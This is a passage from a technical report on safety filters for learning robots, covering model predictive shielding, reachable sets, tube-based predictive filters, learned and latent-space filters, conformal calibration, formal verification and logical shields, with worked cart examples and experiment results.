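
The filter checks the fallback by simulation before relying on it, so the fallback doesn't have to be proven in advance to work from every state. The fallback can even be a neural network. Bastani trained one to steady a simulated cart that balances a pole, while the task policy tried to move the cart to the right. The task policy had trained on runs of 200 steps and was perfectly safe in runs of that length. In runs of 1,000 steps, its safety fell almost to zero without the filter, but it remained safe with it. A filter without the trained fallback was also safe, but it could hardly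 move the cart because it had to stay in the small set of states known to be safe.

Each decision takes time proportional to N, and a filter that runs out of time can reject the action. The quality of the fallback determines how often the filter intervenes. Hsu and colleagues note that with the best possible fallback and the largest safe set, model predictive shielding becomes the least-restrictive filter.

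### Forward reachable sets

When the model is uncertain, the real robot may not follow a single simulated path, so the filter can compute *forward reachable sets* instead. These contain every state the robot could be in after one step, two steps and so on, for all disturbances within the bounds. The filter passes the task action only if none of these sets touches the failure set and the last one lies entirely inside the known safe set. The recursive argument then holds for every permitted disturbance.

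Suppose the cart begins full braking 1.5 m from the wall at 2 m/s, with a possible push of 0.5 m/s² in either direction. Half a second later, it is between 0.69 and 0.81 m from the wall. It stops between 0.17 and 0.70 m from the wall, so the filter accepts the plan. If braking began at 1.3 m, the range of possible stopping points would include the wall, and the filter would reject the plan even though the cart would stop 30 cm short without a push.

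The backward reachable tube described in the previous section starts from the failure set and covers all states and all control strategies. A forward set starts from one state and follows one fallback policy, which makes it much easier to compute. But the fallback policy does not adapt to the computed sets, so the filter may reject an action that a different fallback manoeuvre would have made safe.

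The same check works in places the robot has not mapped. Hsu and colleagues describe a filter that rejects any action that would leave the robot unable to stop within the space it has already seen to be free. If the obstacles don't move, this keeps the robot from hitting any it has not yet detected.

When the disturbance bounds are unknown, a filter can estimate them from data. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) uses a statistical model that attaches error bars to its predictions. The filter accepts a state if the fallback would recover from it with high probability. When the filter ran at every training step, its checks took up most of the training time.

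### Tube-based predictive filters

A *predictive safety filter* searches for a new backup plan at each control step instead of relying on one fixed fallback. It considers sequences of N inputs that keep the simulated robot out of the failure set and end in a known safe set, and picks one whose first input is as close as possible to the task policy's action. The robot carries out only that input, and then the filter plans again. Wabersich and colleagues stress that the robot need never follow a backup plan to its end, as long as one always exists.

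A plan found at one step also provides a plan for the next. The filter drops the first input, which the robot has already carried out, and adds a final input that keeps the robot in the known safe set. If the optimisation finds nothing better in time, the robot can follow this plan.

Disturbances will push the robot off its plan, so *tube-based* filters add a tracking controller that steers it back and compute a tube around the plan that contains every possible deviation. If the controller removes a fifth of any deviation at each step and the disturbance adds at most 1 cm, the deviation never exceeds 5 cm. The filter then expands the failure set by 5 cm in every direction and reserves part of the motors' power for corrections.

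The cart might plan with only 1.5 m/s² of braking and keep 0.5 m/s² to counter pushes. With a 5 cm tube, it would need 1.38 m to stop from 2 m/s, compared with 1 m without disturbances. But it would stop within 5 cm of the planned point, whereas full braking without corrections left a range of 53 cm.

*Robust Predictive Output-Feedback Safety Filter for Uncertain Nonlinear Control Systems* (Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig, 2022) extends this method to robots with noisy sensors. The filter keeps a running bound on the error in the estimated state and widens the safety margin to cover that error. It adds little computation at run time, but the engineer must establish beforehand how quickly both the estimation error and the tracking error shrink. Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig demonstrated the filter on a simulated mass on a spring.

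### Choosing between the families

| Filter | What the engineer needs beforehand | Work at each control step | Caution | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching filter from reachability | Model, disturbance bounds, value function on a grid | Look up a table | Lowest; acts only at the edge of the largest safe set | All time, for every disturbance within the bounds, apart from grid errors |
| Control barrier function | Model, valid h, choice of α | Solve a small quadratic program | Acts before the edge; safe set depends on h | All time if the condition can always be met; covers disturbances only if h allows for them |
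| Model predictive shielding | Accurate model, fallback policy, known safe set | Simulate one path of up to N steps | Depends on the fallback and on N | All time, if the model is exact |
| Shielding with forward reachable sets | The same, plus disturbance bounds | Compute up to N sets of states | Higher, because the sets widen | All time, for every disturbance within the bounds |
| Tube-based predictive filter | Model, disturbance bounds, tracking controller, tube, known safe set | Optimise a plan of N steps | Low with a long horizon, plus the width of the tube | All time, for every disturbance within the bounds, if a plan exists at the start |

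Wabersich and colleagues compared several of these filters on the simulated pendulum from the previous section. The reachability calculation took about a minute on a laptop before the run. The barrier filter removed the chatter but had a noticeably smaller safe set. A predictive filter that planned 20 steps ahead changed the controller's commands least of all the practical filters, but it needed several orders of magnitude more computation during the run. When it planned only two steps ahead, it changed the commands the most.

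Engineers also combine the methods. Wabersich and colleagues describe a drone that a pilot flies at up to 100 km/h while a filter keeps it inside a permitted area. The filter simulates a backup manoeuvre and applies a barrier condition along the simulated path, and the calculation is light enough to run on board.

### Two tests on hardware

*ORN-CBF* (2025) paired a barrier filter with a planner on a small wheeled robot. The planner ran 20 times a second and the filter 200 times a second, both on the robot's own computer. A neural network supplied the barrier function, so the filter lacked the full guarantee in the table. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* reports that the robot completed all ten randomly arranged obstacle courses with the filter, while the best planner without one completed seven. The barrier value became slightly negative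 at times, but the robot did not collide because the filter treated obstacles as larger than they were.

In *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control*, Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues (2021) tested a predictive filter on a 1:28-scale car on a track 80 cm wide. The filter planned 60 steps (0.75 seconds) ahead and updated its plan 80 times a second. Its known safe set consisted of states near the centre line from which a simple controller could follow the track. A motion-capture system measured the car's position, and a laptop did the calculations.

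In one experiment, a person first drove the car normally with a joystick, then deliberately failed to steer round corners or swerved at the wall. The filter barely changed the normal driving and kept the car on the track throughout the recorded lap. In another, a neural network learned to race by imitating an expert controller. The filter repeatedly had to stop it from cutting corners in the first round of training, but made almost no major corrections by the fifth.

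Tearle and colleagues had to relax the theory to make the filter work on the real car. They let the optimiser plan trajectories beyond the track limits, at a high penalty, so that it would always return a solution. They also checked the known safe set only for bends of constant curvature, so its guarantee does not strictly hold where one bend meets the next.

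## Protecting a controller while it learns

The filters described so far rely on a model and disturbance bounds that an engineer fixes beforehand. The safety guarantee still holds as a learning robot's task policy changes, because the filter assumes nothing about the policy. Errors in the model are more serious. Very wide disturbance bounds can leave the robot too little room to practise, while narrow ones may not cover the real disturbances. The robot can reduce this uncertainty by measuring its own motion as it practises. The filter also affects what the robot experiences and therefore what it learns.

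### Estimating the disturbance from data

Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, start with wide bounds and revise them as data come in. They treat the disturbance as an unknown function of the state, d(x), which covers everything the model leaves out. The difference between the measured acceleration and the model's prediction gives one sample of it. They then fit a *Gaussian process*, a statistical method that estimates a whole function from scattered samples and attaches error bars that widen away from the data. If the estimate at state x is m(x) with standard deviation σ(x), the new bound is

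m(x) − zσ(x) ≤ d(x) ≤ m(x) + zσ(x),

where z = 1.96 gives 95% confidence. The program recomputes the safety value function V with this bound, and the filter switches to the new safe set.

If the cart's filter at first allows for a push of 1 m/s², the cart needs 2 m to stop from 2 m/s. After some driving, the Gaussian process might estimate the push at 0.2 m/s² towards the wall, give or take 0.2. The worst case is then 0.4 m/s², so the stopping distance falls to 1.25 m and the cart can practise at that speed 75 cm closer to the wall.

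Recomputing V can take seconds or minutes, and the new bound may be wrong, so the filter intervenes when confidence in the bound is low, as well as at the boundary of the safe set. Confidence here is the probability that the disturbance at the current state lies within the bound, given all measurements so far. It is 95% just after an update. If the cart then repeatedly measures pushes near 0.4 m/s², the estimate moves to the edge of the bound and confidence drops to about 50%. Once confidence falls below the engineer's chosen threshold, the cart brakes, even if it is far from the wall. The learning controller takes over again when confidence recovers.

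The 95% applies to each state separately, which is much weaker than 95% confidence in the whole safe set. But Fisac and colleagues prove that the robot can stay safe if the bound holds at all states where V equals some level between zero and the robot's current value, because the fallback policy can then keep V from dropping below that level. For example, if the floor is steeper than assumed only in the last 30 cm before the wall, the cart can stay safe by keeping V above 0.3.

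A filter could estimate the probability that such a level exists and intervene when that probability becomes too low. This would limit the chance of ever failing, but the calculation is slow, and standard numerical methods can handle only about 25 sample states at once. The faster check described above uses only the current state, so it shows that the fallback will probably keep V from falling at this moment, but not that it will do so later.

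### The quadrotor experiments

Fisac and colleagues tested the framework on quadrotor drones that learned to follow a changing target height. The state consisted of altitude and vertical speed, and the failure set was the floor and a ceiling at 2.8 m. A motion-capture system measured the position, and a separate controller kept the vehicle level. The learning algorithm was a policy-gradient method, which adjusts a policy's parameters in the direction that seems to raise the reward.

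In the first experiment, every parameter started at zero, so the quadrotor's first action in mid-air was to fall. The filter, which used a fixed bound of 1.5 m/s², commanded full thrust and stopped the fall just above the floor. It kept intervening until, after about 40 seconds, the learned controller could climb. After a minute, the quadrotor roughly followed a target that alternated between 1.5 m and 0.1 m, and it had never crashed. The overrides slowed the learning, because data recorded under full thrust are little help in judging how well the learner's own commands would have worked.

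The second experiment added the updates. After ten seconds of flight, the program fitted a new bound and recomputed the safe set in about two seconds. With so little data, the bound was too narrow and the safe set was too large. The quadrotor soon measured disturbances near the edge of the bound, and the confidence check repeatedly kept it away from the floor. A third safe set, based on 20 seconds of data, was smaller than the second but larger than the original, and the confidence check did not intervene again. Brunke and colleagues describe a similar weakness in classical adaptive control, which tends to overfit to the latest observations.

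In the third experiment, the researchers placed a fan on the floor and switched it on after about 45 seconds. It blew sideways and slightly upwards, so it affected the quadrotor more at lower heights. With the confidence check, the quadrotor detected the mismatch near the floor and avoided that region for the rest of the flight. Without the check, it hit the ground several times, although its filter allowed for disturbances of up to 2 m/s². The bound stayed fixed in both flights, so the confidence check accounts for the difference. However, the airflow strengthened gradually, which gave the quadrotor some warning. A strong force that appeared suddenly near the floor might leave no time to react.

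### The best policy a filtered robot can learn

The first section mentioned a theorem by Oh and colleagues that training with a perfect filter costs no achievable performance. The proof treats the robot and its filter as a single environment in which the policy may propose anything. Let φ(x, a) be the action that the filter sends to the motors when the policy proposes a in state x, and let Q(x, a) be the highest total reward the robot can expect after carrying out a and acting safely from then on. Then

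max over all a of Q(x, φ(x, a)) = max over safe a of Q(x, a).

The two sides are equal because a perfect filter turns every proposed action into a safe one and leaves safe actions unchanged. The filtered problem therefore has the same optimal value as the original problem restricted to safe policies. A policy within ε of the optimum in the filtered environment is equally close in the original one if it runs through the same filter.

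Besides the conditions in the first section, the theorem requires that the rewards be bounded and that both the rewards and the filter stay fixed. Fisac's framework does not keep the filter fixed while it is updating the safe set, because an update may change how the filter treats the same proposal.

If the filter is too cautious, the equality fails because some safe actions never reach the motors. However long the learner trains, it can do no better than the best policy the filter permits. A cart whose filter still allows for a push of 1 m/s² can travel at no more than 1.4 m/s when it is 1 m from the wall. If the push never actually exceeds 0.4 m/s², about 1.8 m/s would be safe, but the cart can never learn to use the extra speed because the filter blocks it.

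Oh and colleagues tested their approach on a simulated wheeled robot that had to circle quickly inside a square wall or reach a goal among pillars. Its observations had 40 or more variables, too many for a grid, so they trained a fallback policy and an approximate value function by reinforcement learning. One filter used the learned values directly, and the other simulated the fallback policy, as in model predictive shielding, with a stopped robot as the known safe state.

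The simulating filter allowed no violations in five training runs on each task. The value-based filter allowed some, but fewer than either of two unfiltered methods. The filtered policies' final rewards were at least as high as those of the unfiltered ones. On the circling task, the simulating filter also sped up learning, probably because high speeds near the wall would otherwise have caused many crashes. Neither filter met the theorem's definition of perfect, so the experiments suggest that the theorem is useful even when its assumptions don't strictly hold. The violation counts cover only the task policy's training, which took 100,000 to 150,000 steps. The fallback had already trained for two million steps in the simulator, where crashes do no damage.

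### Which action gets the credit

When a filter changes an action, the learning algorithm can attribute the resulting reward to either the action the policy proposed or the one the robot carried out. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig explain in *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) that on-policy algorithms must record the proposed action because they learn only from the current policy's behaviour. Off-policy algorithms can learn from any controller's data, so they may record the corrected action and treat the filter as an expert.

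*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found in its experiments that recording the corrected action helped when the filter chose the nearest safe action, but hurt when the filter substituted a different one. This may be because substitutes differ more from what the policy would have done.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to train a controller with a filter that replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. The first treats the filter as part of the environment and attributes the result to the action the controller proposed. The second treats the filter as the last layer of the policy, attributes the result to the corrected action, and differentiates the filter to find how a change in the proposed action would change the corrected one. Both have the same best achievable performance, and for some algorithms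 with randomised policies they produce identical updates.

Both also suffer from what Markgraf and colleagues call *action aliasing*, in which many unsafe proposals lead to the same correction and hence the same reward. At 1.5 m from the wall and 2 m/s, the barrier filter from the previous section turns proposals of +1, 0 and −1 m/s² all into −1.5 m/s². Suppose the task would go better if the cart braked at 1.8 m/s². A learner that proposes +1 gets no signal to brake harder, because a slightly lower proposal receives the same reward.

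In the first approach, the reward estimate becomes flat across the unsafe actions. In the second, the derivative of the correction with respect to the proposal is zero in the direction of the safe set. The effect was worse for the second approach in the experiments, because its derivative is exactly zero, whereas a learned reward estimate is rarely perfectly flat and its errors can help by chance.

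The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward that grows with the square of the correction, w‖u − u_safe‖². A proposal of +1 then receives a larger penalty than a proposal of −1, which pushes the learner towards the safe actions. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found that this form worked best in their experiments. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, training with a constant penalty for each intervention performed better than training without a penalty. However, penalties change the objective, and a large w can make the policy more cautious than safety requires.

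### Depending on the filter

A policy trained with a filter may come to depend on it. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight within position limits slightly smaller than the figure. They filtered the training actions, penalised corrections, and started each run from a state where the filter could find a safe plan. Then they tested each policy with and without the filter, with a maximum score of 250.

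| Training | Score with filter | Score without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With a small penalty, the policy relied on the filter's corrections and could barely do the task without them. With a penalty weight of 10, the average score held up when the researchers removed the filter, but every policy then broke the limits. The policy trained without a filter scored higher when run without one because it could ignore the limits.

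Filtered training also leaves gaps in the data. The robot never enters states beyond the boundary, so its policy is not trained to recover from them. A Gaussian process likewise gets no measurements from states the filter blocks, although accurate bounds matter most near the edge of the safe set.

With the filter, the drone broke its limits in about 0.2% of training steps, compared with 67% to 83% without it. The remaining violations occurred because the researchers let the filter exceed the limits, at a penalty, so that it could always return an answer. Each training step took about five times as long with the filter, but the drone needed 2.5 times fewer steps to reach a score of 200.

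### Constrained reinforcement learning

Much of the research on safe reinforcement learning uses no filter. It works with a *constrained Markov decision process*, in which each step has a cost c as well as a reward. The algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected reward that satisfies

E[ Σ c(x_k, u_k) ] ≤ d,

where E denotes an average over many runs and d is the cost budget. A common method subtracts λ times the cost from the reward, and raises the multiplier λ while the average cost is over budget. Constrained Policy Optimization, one of the two unfiltered methods in Oh's comparison, instead limits how far each update can change the policy while trying to keep its expected cost within the budget.

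If training succeeds, the finished policy meets the budget on average, although individual runs can still fail badly. During training, even the average can exceed the budget, because the algorithm learns which actions count against the budget by trying them. On the task with pillars, Constrained Policy Optimization caused the most violations of the four methods and took much longer to reach a similar reward. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues could not get it to converge on their drone task.

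A filter with valid bounds protects the robot from the first training step onward, and the guarantee holds after training if the filter stays in place. If the bounds are estimated from data, the protection is only probabilistic. Constrained reinforcement learning needs neither a model nor a safe set, and the finished policy runs without a filter. It is better suited to limiting costs that matter in total, such as energy use or wear, than to preventing failures that must never happen. A ban on failure is the extreme case of a zero budget, as Oh and colleagues point out.

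### Learning on real machines

Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, review research with a focus on offline learning, in which training is usually separate from the robot's operation. They describe reinforcement learning without a model as needing a lot of data and list its intrinsic safety guarantees as "none". Bayesian optimisation, a statistical search that uses earlier trials to choose the next one, is easier to run on hardware. It tunes a few settings of a conventional controller in a small number of trials, and the result keeps that controller's properties. Fisac's quadrotor also learned only a few settings, which helps explain how it could improve within a minute.

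Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained control policies in simulation, then tested them on a real drone. With the filter active in flight, their best policy, which was also trained with a filter, scored 316 out of 375, compared with 264 for a policy trained without a filter or penalty. But a policy trained without a filter but with a penalty for breaking the limits scored 312, so filtering during training added little to the final performance. The simulator for this test included noise and varied the drone's dynamics, and the filtered policies broke the limits in 3% to 12% of training steps. Training on the real drone would have required a filter that enforced its limits more strictly.

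## Learning the filter when the system is too large to compute

A grid can hold the safety value function V for about six state variables, but even a small 128 by 128 pixel colour image contains about 50,000 numbers. Neural networks can approximate V for systems with this many inputs because they do not store a separate value for every state, but they lack the grid's guarantee. A network can be wrong in states that its training did not cover, and if it rates an unsafe state as safe, the filter intervenes too late.

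### Why learning needs a discount

A grid program applies the recursion to every grid point until the values settle. A network instead learns from samples, each consisting of a state, an action and the state that followed. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the recursion so that standard reinforcement-learning methods could solve it. Without a disturbance, their discounted safety Bellman equation is

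V(x) = (1−γ)g(x) + γ min{ g(x), max_u V(f(x, u)) },

where the discount factor γ is slightly less than 1. One can read γ as the probability that the run continues for another step. With probability 1−γ it ends immediately, and its score is the present margin g(x).

Without the discount, the equation has the false solutions mentioned earlier. The grid program avoids them by starting from V = g. A network starts from random weights, and each update changes its values in many states at once, so choosing its starting values carefully gives little protection against false solutions.

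The discount removes the false solutions. Suppose two guesses for V differ by at most 1 m in any state. After one update of every state, they differ by at most γ metres. With γ = 0.9, the gap shrinks to about half a centimetre after 50 updates, so every starting guess leads to the same answer. Mathematicians call such an update a *contraction*. The argument applies to values stored in a table, but a neural network may still fail to converge.

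The doomed cart from the earlier sections, 0.8 m from the wall at 2 m/s, shows how the updates work. Each step again lasts half a second. Under full braking, the margin goes from 0.8 to 0.05 to −0.2, where the cart stops. We set γ = 0.9 and start with V = g. The first update gives

- 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.125 for the cart's present state, and
- 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × (−0.2) = −0.175 for the state half a second later.

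The second update of the present state uses this new value and gives 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × (−0.175) ≈ −0.08. Further updates don't change the result. In training, a network moves only part of the way towards each new value.

The sign is correct, but the true value is −0.2. The discount mixes some of the present margin into every step, which makes a cart that is still clear of the wall look safer than it is. With γ = 0.8, the same state settles at +0.04, and the filter would treat an unavoidable crash as avoidable. The error vanishes as γ approaches 1, as *λ-Reachability* (2026) notes, but the updates then converge more slowly.

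In *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021) give a discounted equation for determining whether a robot can reach a target without entering the failure set on the way. They prove that, for any discount factor γ, the exact solution includes only states from which the robot can succeed, so any error caused by discounting is on the cautious side. If the robot can stay safe for ever once it reaches the target, as a cart parked clear of the wall can, then it can also stay safe for ever from every state in the solution.

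### Why a margin teaches more than a crash

Isaacs's reason for measuring the closest approach instead of capture also applies to learning. A cart 0.8 m from the wall and moving towards it at 2 m/s would stop 1.2 m past the wall if it braked at 1 m/s², but only 0.2 m past it at 2 m/s². The margins of −1.2 and −0.2 show that braking harder is better, whereas a signal that recorded only whether the cart crashed would give both attempts the same score.

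Crash labels also make the value function harder to use. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* shows that when the margin comes from a classifier trained to separate safe images from failures, V stays nearly flat on either side of the boundary and jumps at the boundary itself. A barrier filter needs V to change gradually so that it can start correcting early. Penalising steep gradients in the classifier produced a smoother margin without additional labels. Combining this penalty with training on data from both the task policy and the fallback doubled the task-completion rate compared with earlier switching filters.

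### Learning from equations or a simulator

DeepReach, which Bansal and Tomlin introduced in 2021, trains a network directly on the Hamilton-Jacobi equation. The program picks random states and times, measures how far the network's V is from satisfying the equation there, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. At the final time, V must equal the known margin g, and the correct values spread backwards in time from there. The method needs the robot's equations of motion but no recorded crashes.

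If those equations are unavailable or too complicated, the network can learn by trial and error in a simulator, using the discounted equation. Fisac and colleagues trained policies this way for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables, and checked their method against exact solutions for smaller systems. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) lists later work with up to 112 variables, most of them from laser distance sensors. But most of the model-free methods it lists also ignore disturbances.

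ISAACS, which Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac introduced in 2023, adds them by training two networks against each other. One controls the robot and tries to keep the smallest margin as large as possible. The other chooses the disturbance, such as a push, and tries to make the margin as small as possible. The underlying equation, which *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives in a more general form, is

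V(x) = (1−γ)g(x) + γ min{ g(x), max_u min_d V(f(x, u, d)) }.

This method is Isaacs's pursuit game with learned players. The simulator must let the second network set the disturbance. A grid-based program tries the possible disturbances at every point, but the learned opponent may miss the worst one, so a controller that beats a weak opponent may look safer than it is. The largest system that Ganai and colleagues list for this method has five state variables, which a grid could just about handle.

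### Safety filters in a learned world model

There are no equations or accurate simulators for many household failures, such as spilling the contents of an open bag. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) therefore ran the reachability calculation inside a *world model*, a network trained on recordings to predict what the robot's cameras will see next. The model compresses each image into a shorter list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how an action will change that state.

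Building a latent safety filter takes three steps. Engineers first train the world model on recordings of varied behaviour, including failures. They then train a classifier on images labelled as safe or failed, and its output serves as the margin g. Finally, a reinforcement-learning program solves the discounted equation on runs simulated in the world model, so this step requires no more real spills. If the world model predicts several possible next states, the program averages over them instead of assuming the worst.

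Nakamura and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated car avoiding an obstacle, a problem small enough to solve exactly on a grid. The filter received only images and the car's heading. It wrongly rated 0.3% of states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe. Its fallback policy avoided the obstacle from 240 of 250 starting states in which this was possible, compared with 246 for a network that received the car's true position. When the recordings contained no right turns, the filter classified states as unsafe if the car could avoid the obstacle only by turning right.

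In the second test, a simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch and tilt the red blocks but not topple them, so a rule against collisions would have been no use. The task policy had trained with a penalty for toppling. The researchers compared the latent filter with SQRL, a filter that learns the probability of a failure from a crash-or-no-crash cost and blocks actions above a chosen risk. Both used the same world model and classifier. The results over 50 runs were as follows:

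| Policy | Lifted the block safely | Toppled a red block | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The latent filter was the safest and let the arm finish its task. But the arm toppled a block in one run out of five, which falls far short of the guarantee a grid-based filter provides.

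The third test used a real arm and an open bag of Skittles sweets. The researchers recorded 1,300 runs, including 150 demonstrations that ended in a spill, and labelled the failures by hand. They also trained a deliberately poor task policy on demonstrations in which the bag was secretly sealed, so it learned to lift the bag by the wrong end. This policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. Three of those four spills involved a single sweet. A well-trained policy spilled one sweet in 15 runs, with or without the filter, so the filter did not interfere with it.

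The same filter restrained a human operator who tried to pull the bag up sharply, and it prevented spills from bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth. It failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the encoder recognised the new bags as similar, but that the world model had learned only how Skittles bags move.

### Changing the constraint at deployment

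A filter trained to prevent spills does not protect a vase, so Nakamura and colleagues had to compute a new value function for each new constraint. *AnySafe* (2025) describes a filter that takes the constraint as an additional input, given as an image of what the robot must avoid. During training, the program draws random images from the recordings and treats each as a possible failure. At deployment, the user supplies an image, and the filter keeps the robot away from latent states that resemble it. A calibration step sets how similar a state must be to the image to count as a failure.

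This lets the failure set be changed without retraining, but only using distinctions the world model has learned. If the model encodes two images as almost the same latent state, the filter cannot forbid one and allow the other.

### Testing a learned filter by sampling

Engineers can recover part of the lost guarantee by testing. They choose a safety level, say V ≥ 0.1, draw random states that the network rates at least that high, and run the learned fallback from each one in a simulator. If none of N independent runs fails, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/N. To show a rate below 0.1%, they need about 3,000 runs without a failure. To show a rate below one in a billion, like aviation's threshold, they would need about three billion. If a run fails, they can raise the level and test again with fresh samples.

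The number of runs needed does not depend on the number of state variables, so the method suits large systems. But the result applies only to the simulator and to the way the engineers sampled the states. A task policy that keeps steering the robot into a rarely sampled part of the safe set may lead to failures much more often.

*Conformal calibration* uses recorded outcomes to set a safety filter's threshold. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) applies it to filters that give every action a danger score and refuse actions above the threshold. The researchers collected 598 actions known to be hazardous and set the threshold at the 11th lowest of their scores. If a new hazardous action comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 599 places in the ranking. The chance that the filter allows it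 is therefore at most 11/599, or just under 2%.

The calculation holds for any scoring network, but a poor one will refuse many safe actions. The 2% applies to each hazardous action separately. If a task policy proposed 50 of them and the filter's errors were independent, the filter would have about a 64% chance of accepting at least one. Mootz and colleagues calibrated on random actions, and their guarantee does not yet extend to the actions that a planner chooses.

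### Proving that a small filter is safe

Formal verification covers every state instead of a sample. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks*, applied it to networks that rate a state and an action together. The rating Q(x, u) estimates the safety value if the robot takes action u now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. In this report's sign convention, the filter is safe if two conditions hold whenever Q(x, u) ≥ 0:

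1. The state x is not a failure.
2. After action u, some next action again has Q ≥ 0.

The first condition ensures that the robot hasn't failed so far, and the second ensures that it always has another acceptable action. Neither condition involves the discount, so a network that satisfies both is safe even though it learned from the discounted equation.

A solver searches all states and actions for a counterexample. If it finds one, the program retrains the network on it and the solver searches again. If the solver shows that none exists, the filter is proven safe for the given equations of motion. Retraining tends to make the network more and more cautious until it accepts nothing. Li and colleagues avoided this with a network that processes the state and the action in separate branches and multiplies the results. They verified useful safe sets on all four tasks, while a standard network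 had an empty verified set on each.

The first task was essentially our cart, placed between two walls. The others were a cart moving in two dimensions, a wheeled robot and a two-joint arm. Before verification, the trained networks marked some hazardous states as safe in all four tasks. The largest task had six inputs, counting both state and action, and the network had 2,560 adjustable parameters. Nakamura's filter for the bag of sweets works with latent states of about 98,000 numbers. Formal verification therefore currently works for systems about as small as those a grid can handle, and the filters that most need a proof are far too large for it.

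### When the filter and the controller share a blind spot

A learned filter weakens the argument that a filter is easier to verify than the controller it checks. The learned filter is another neural network, often trained on the same recordings as the controller, so it may fail in the same situations. Suppose a controller proposes a dangerous action in 1% of situations and the filter misses 2% of dangerous actions. If the errors are independent, a dangerous action gets through in 0.02% of situations. If the filter's errors coincide with the controller's, this could rise to as much as 1%.

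Mootz and colleagues observed such a shared error. In their simulation, a ball had to roll through a maze with a randomly placed block that only the camera showed. The planner used a world model whose latent states had lost almost all trace of the block, and a filter built on the same latent states could not detect it either. The researchers made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The filter classified both scenes the same way in every pair. It met its 2% limit on accepted hazards overall but accepted 15% of those caused by the block.

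One remedy is to give the filter a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. This filter distinguished the two scenes in 86% of the pairs and accepted 3% of the block hazards. It also refused about half as many safe actions. The planner reached its goal in 72% of the runs where the goal was reachable, the same as without a filter, compared with 39% when the filter shared the planner's latent states. Adding safety labels to the world model's own training helped little. These results come from a single simulated maze, and a separate encoder still cannot recover what the camera does not show.

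Another remedy is to check the learned fallback before relying on it. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues treat the learned policy as untrusted and simulate its plan first, as in model predictive shielding. The safer of the two filters that Oh and colleagues tested also did this. Simulating the plan restores the guarantee only if the simulation is accurate, so the method does not work for a bag of sweets, which is too hard to simulate accurately.

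A filter can also try to detect that it is outside its training data. UNISafe (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) trains several prediction networks and treats a state as unsafe when they disagree too much. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, show that the networks can agree and still be wrong. They simulated a car with a slippery zone in which it moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The networks made similar incorrect predictions, so the disagreement stayed low, and the car hit an obstacle. In a more complicated task with a simulated robot arm, UNISafe had the fewest failures when the researchers disturbed the world model, but it flagged so many states as unfamiliar that the arm often stalled.

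Cao and Bansal instead compare each prediction with what the cameras show one step later. Their filter uses recent errors to draw a region around the next predicted latent state, and acts on the lowest safety value in that region. When predictions are accurate, the region is small and the filter intervenes little. In the slippery zone, the errors rose immediately, and the filter steered the car away in time.

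They also tested the method on a real arm that had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They replayed recorded runs, some of which had ended with the tomato outside the bin, and counted how many of the failures each filter prevented. When the camera images arrived ten steps late, their filter prevented twice as many failures as the best of the others. The extra calculation raised the time per step from about 18 to 40 milliseconds, still fast enough for the arm.

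The method's formal guarantee is weak. With the settings used on the real arm, it ensures with 75% probability that the region is large enough in about 55% of the steps of a long run. It covers only the size of prediction errors and doesn't guarantee that the tomato lands in the bin. The filter also detects an error only after a prediction has failed, so it cannot help if the first bad prediction already makes failure unavoidable.

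## Shields built from logical rules

Learned filters handle large systems but rarely come with a proof of safety. If a system has finitely many states and actions, a program can compute an exact safety filter, called a *shield*, which lists the actions allowed in each state. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues applied shields to robots and programs that learn in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). An engineer writes the safety rule in formal logic and supplies a rough model of the environment. A program then computes the shield from the rule and the model before learning starts.

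### From a rule to an automaton

Alshiekh and colleagues explain the method with a hot-water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. Frequent switching wears out the valve, so the controller must keep each new setting for some time. A smaller tank, holding 8 litres, is easy to solve by hand. Its level, in whole litres, must stay between 1 and 7. Each second, the controller chooses whether the valve is open or closed. The level rises by 0 to 2 litres per second when the valve is open and falls by 0 or 1 when it is closed. The controller must keep each new setting for at least two seconds.

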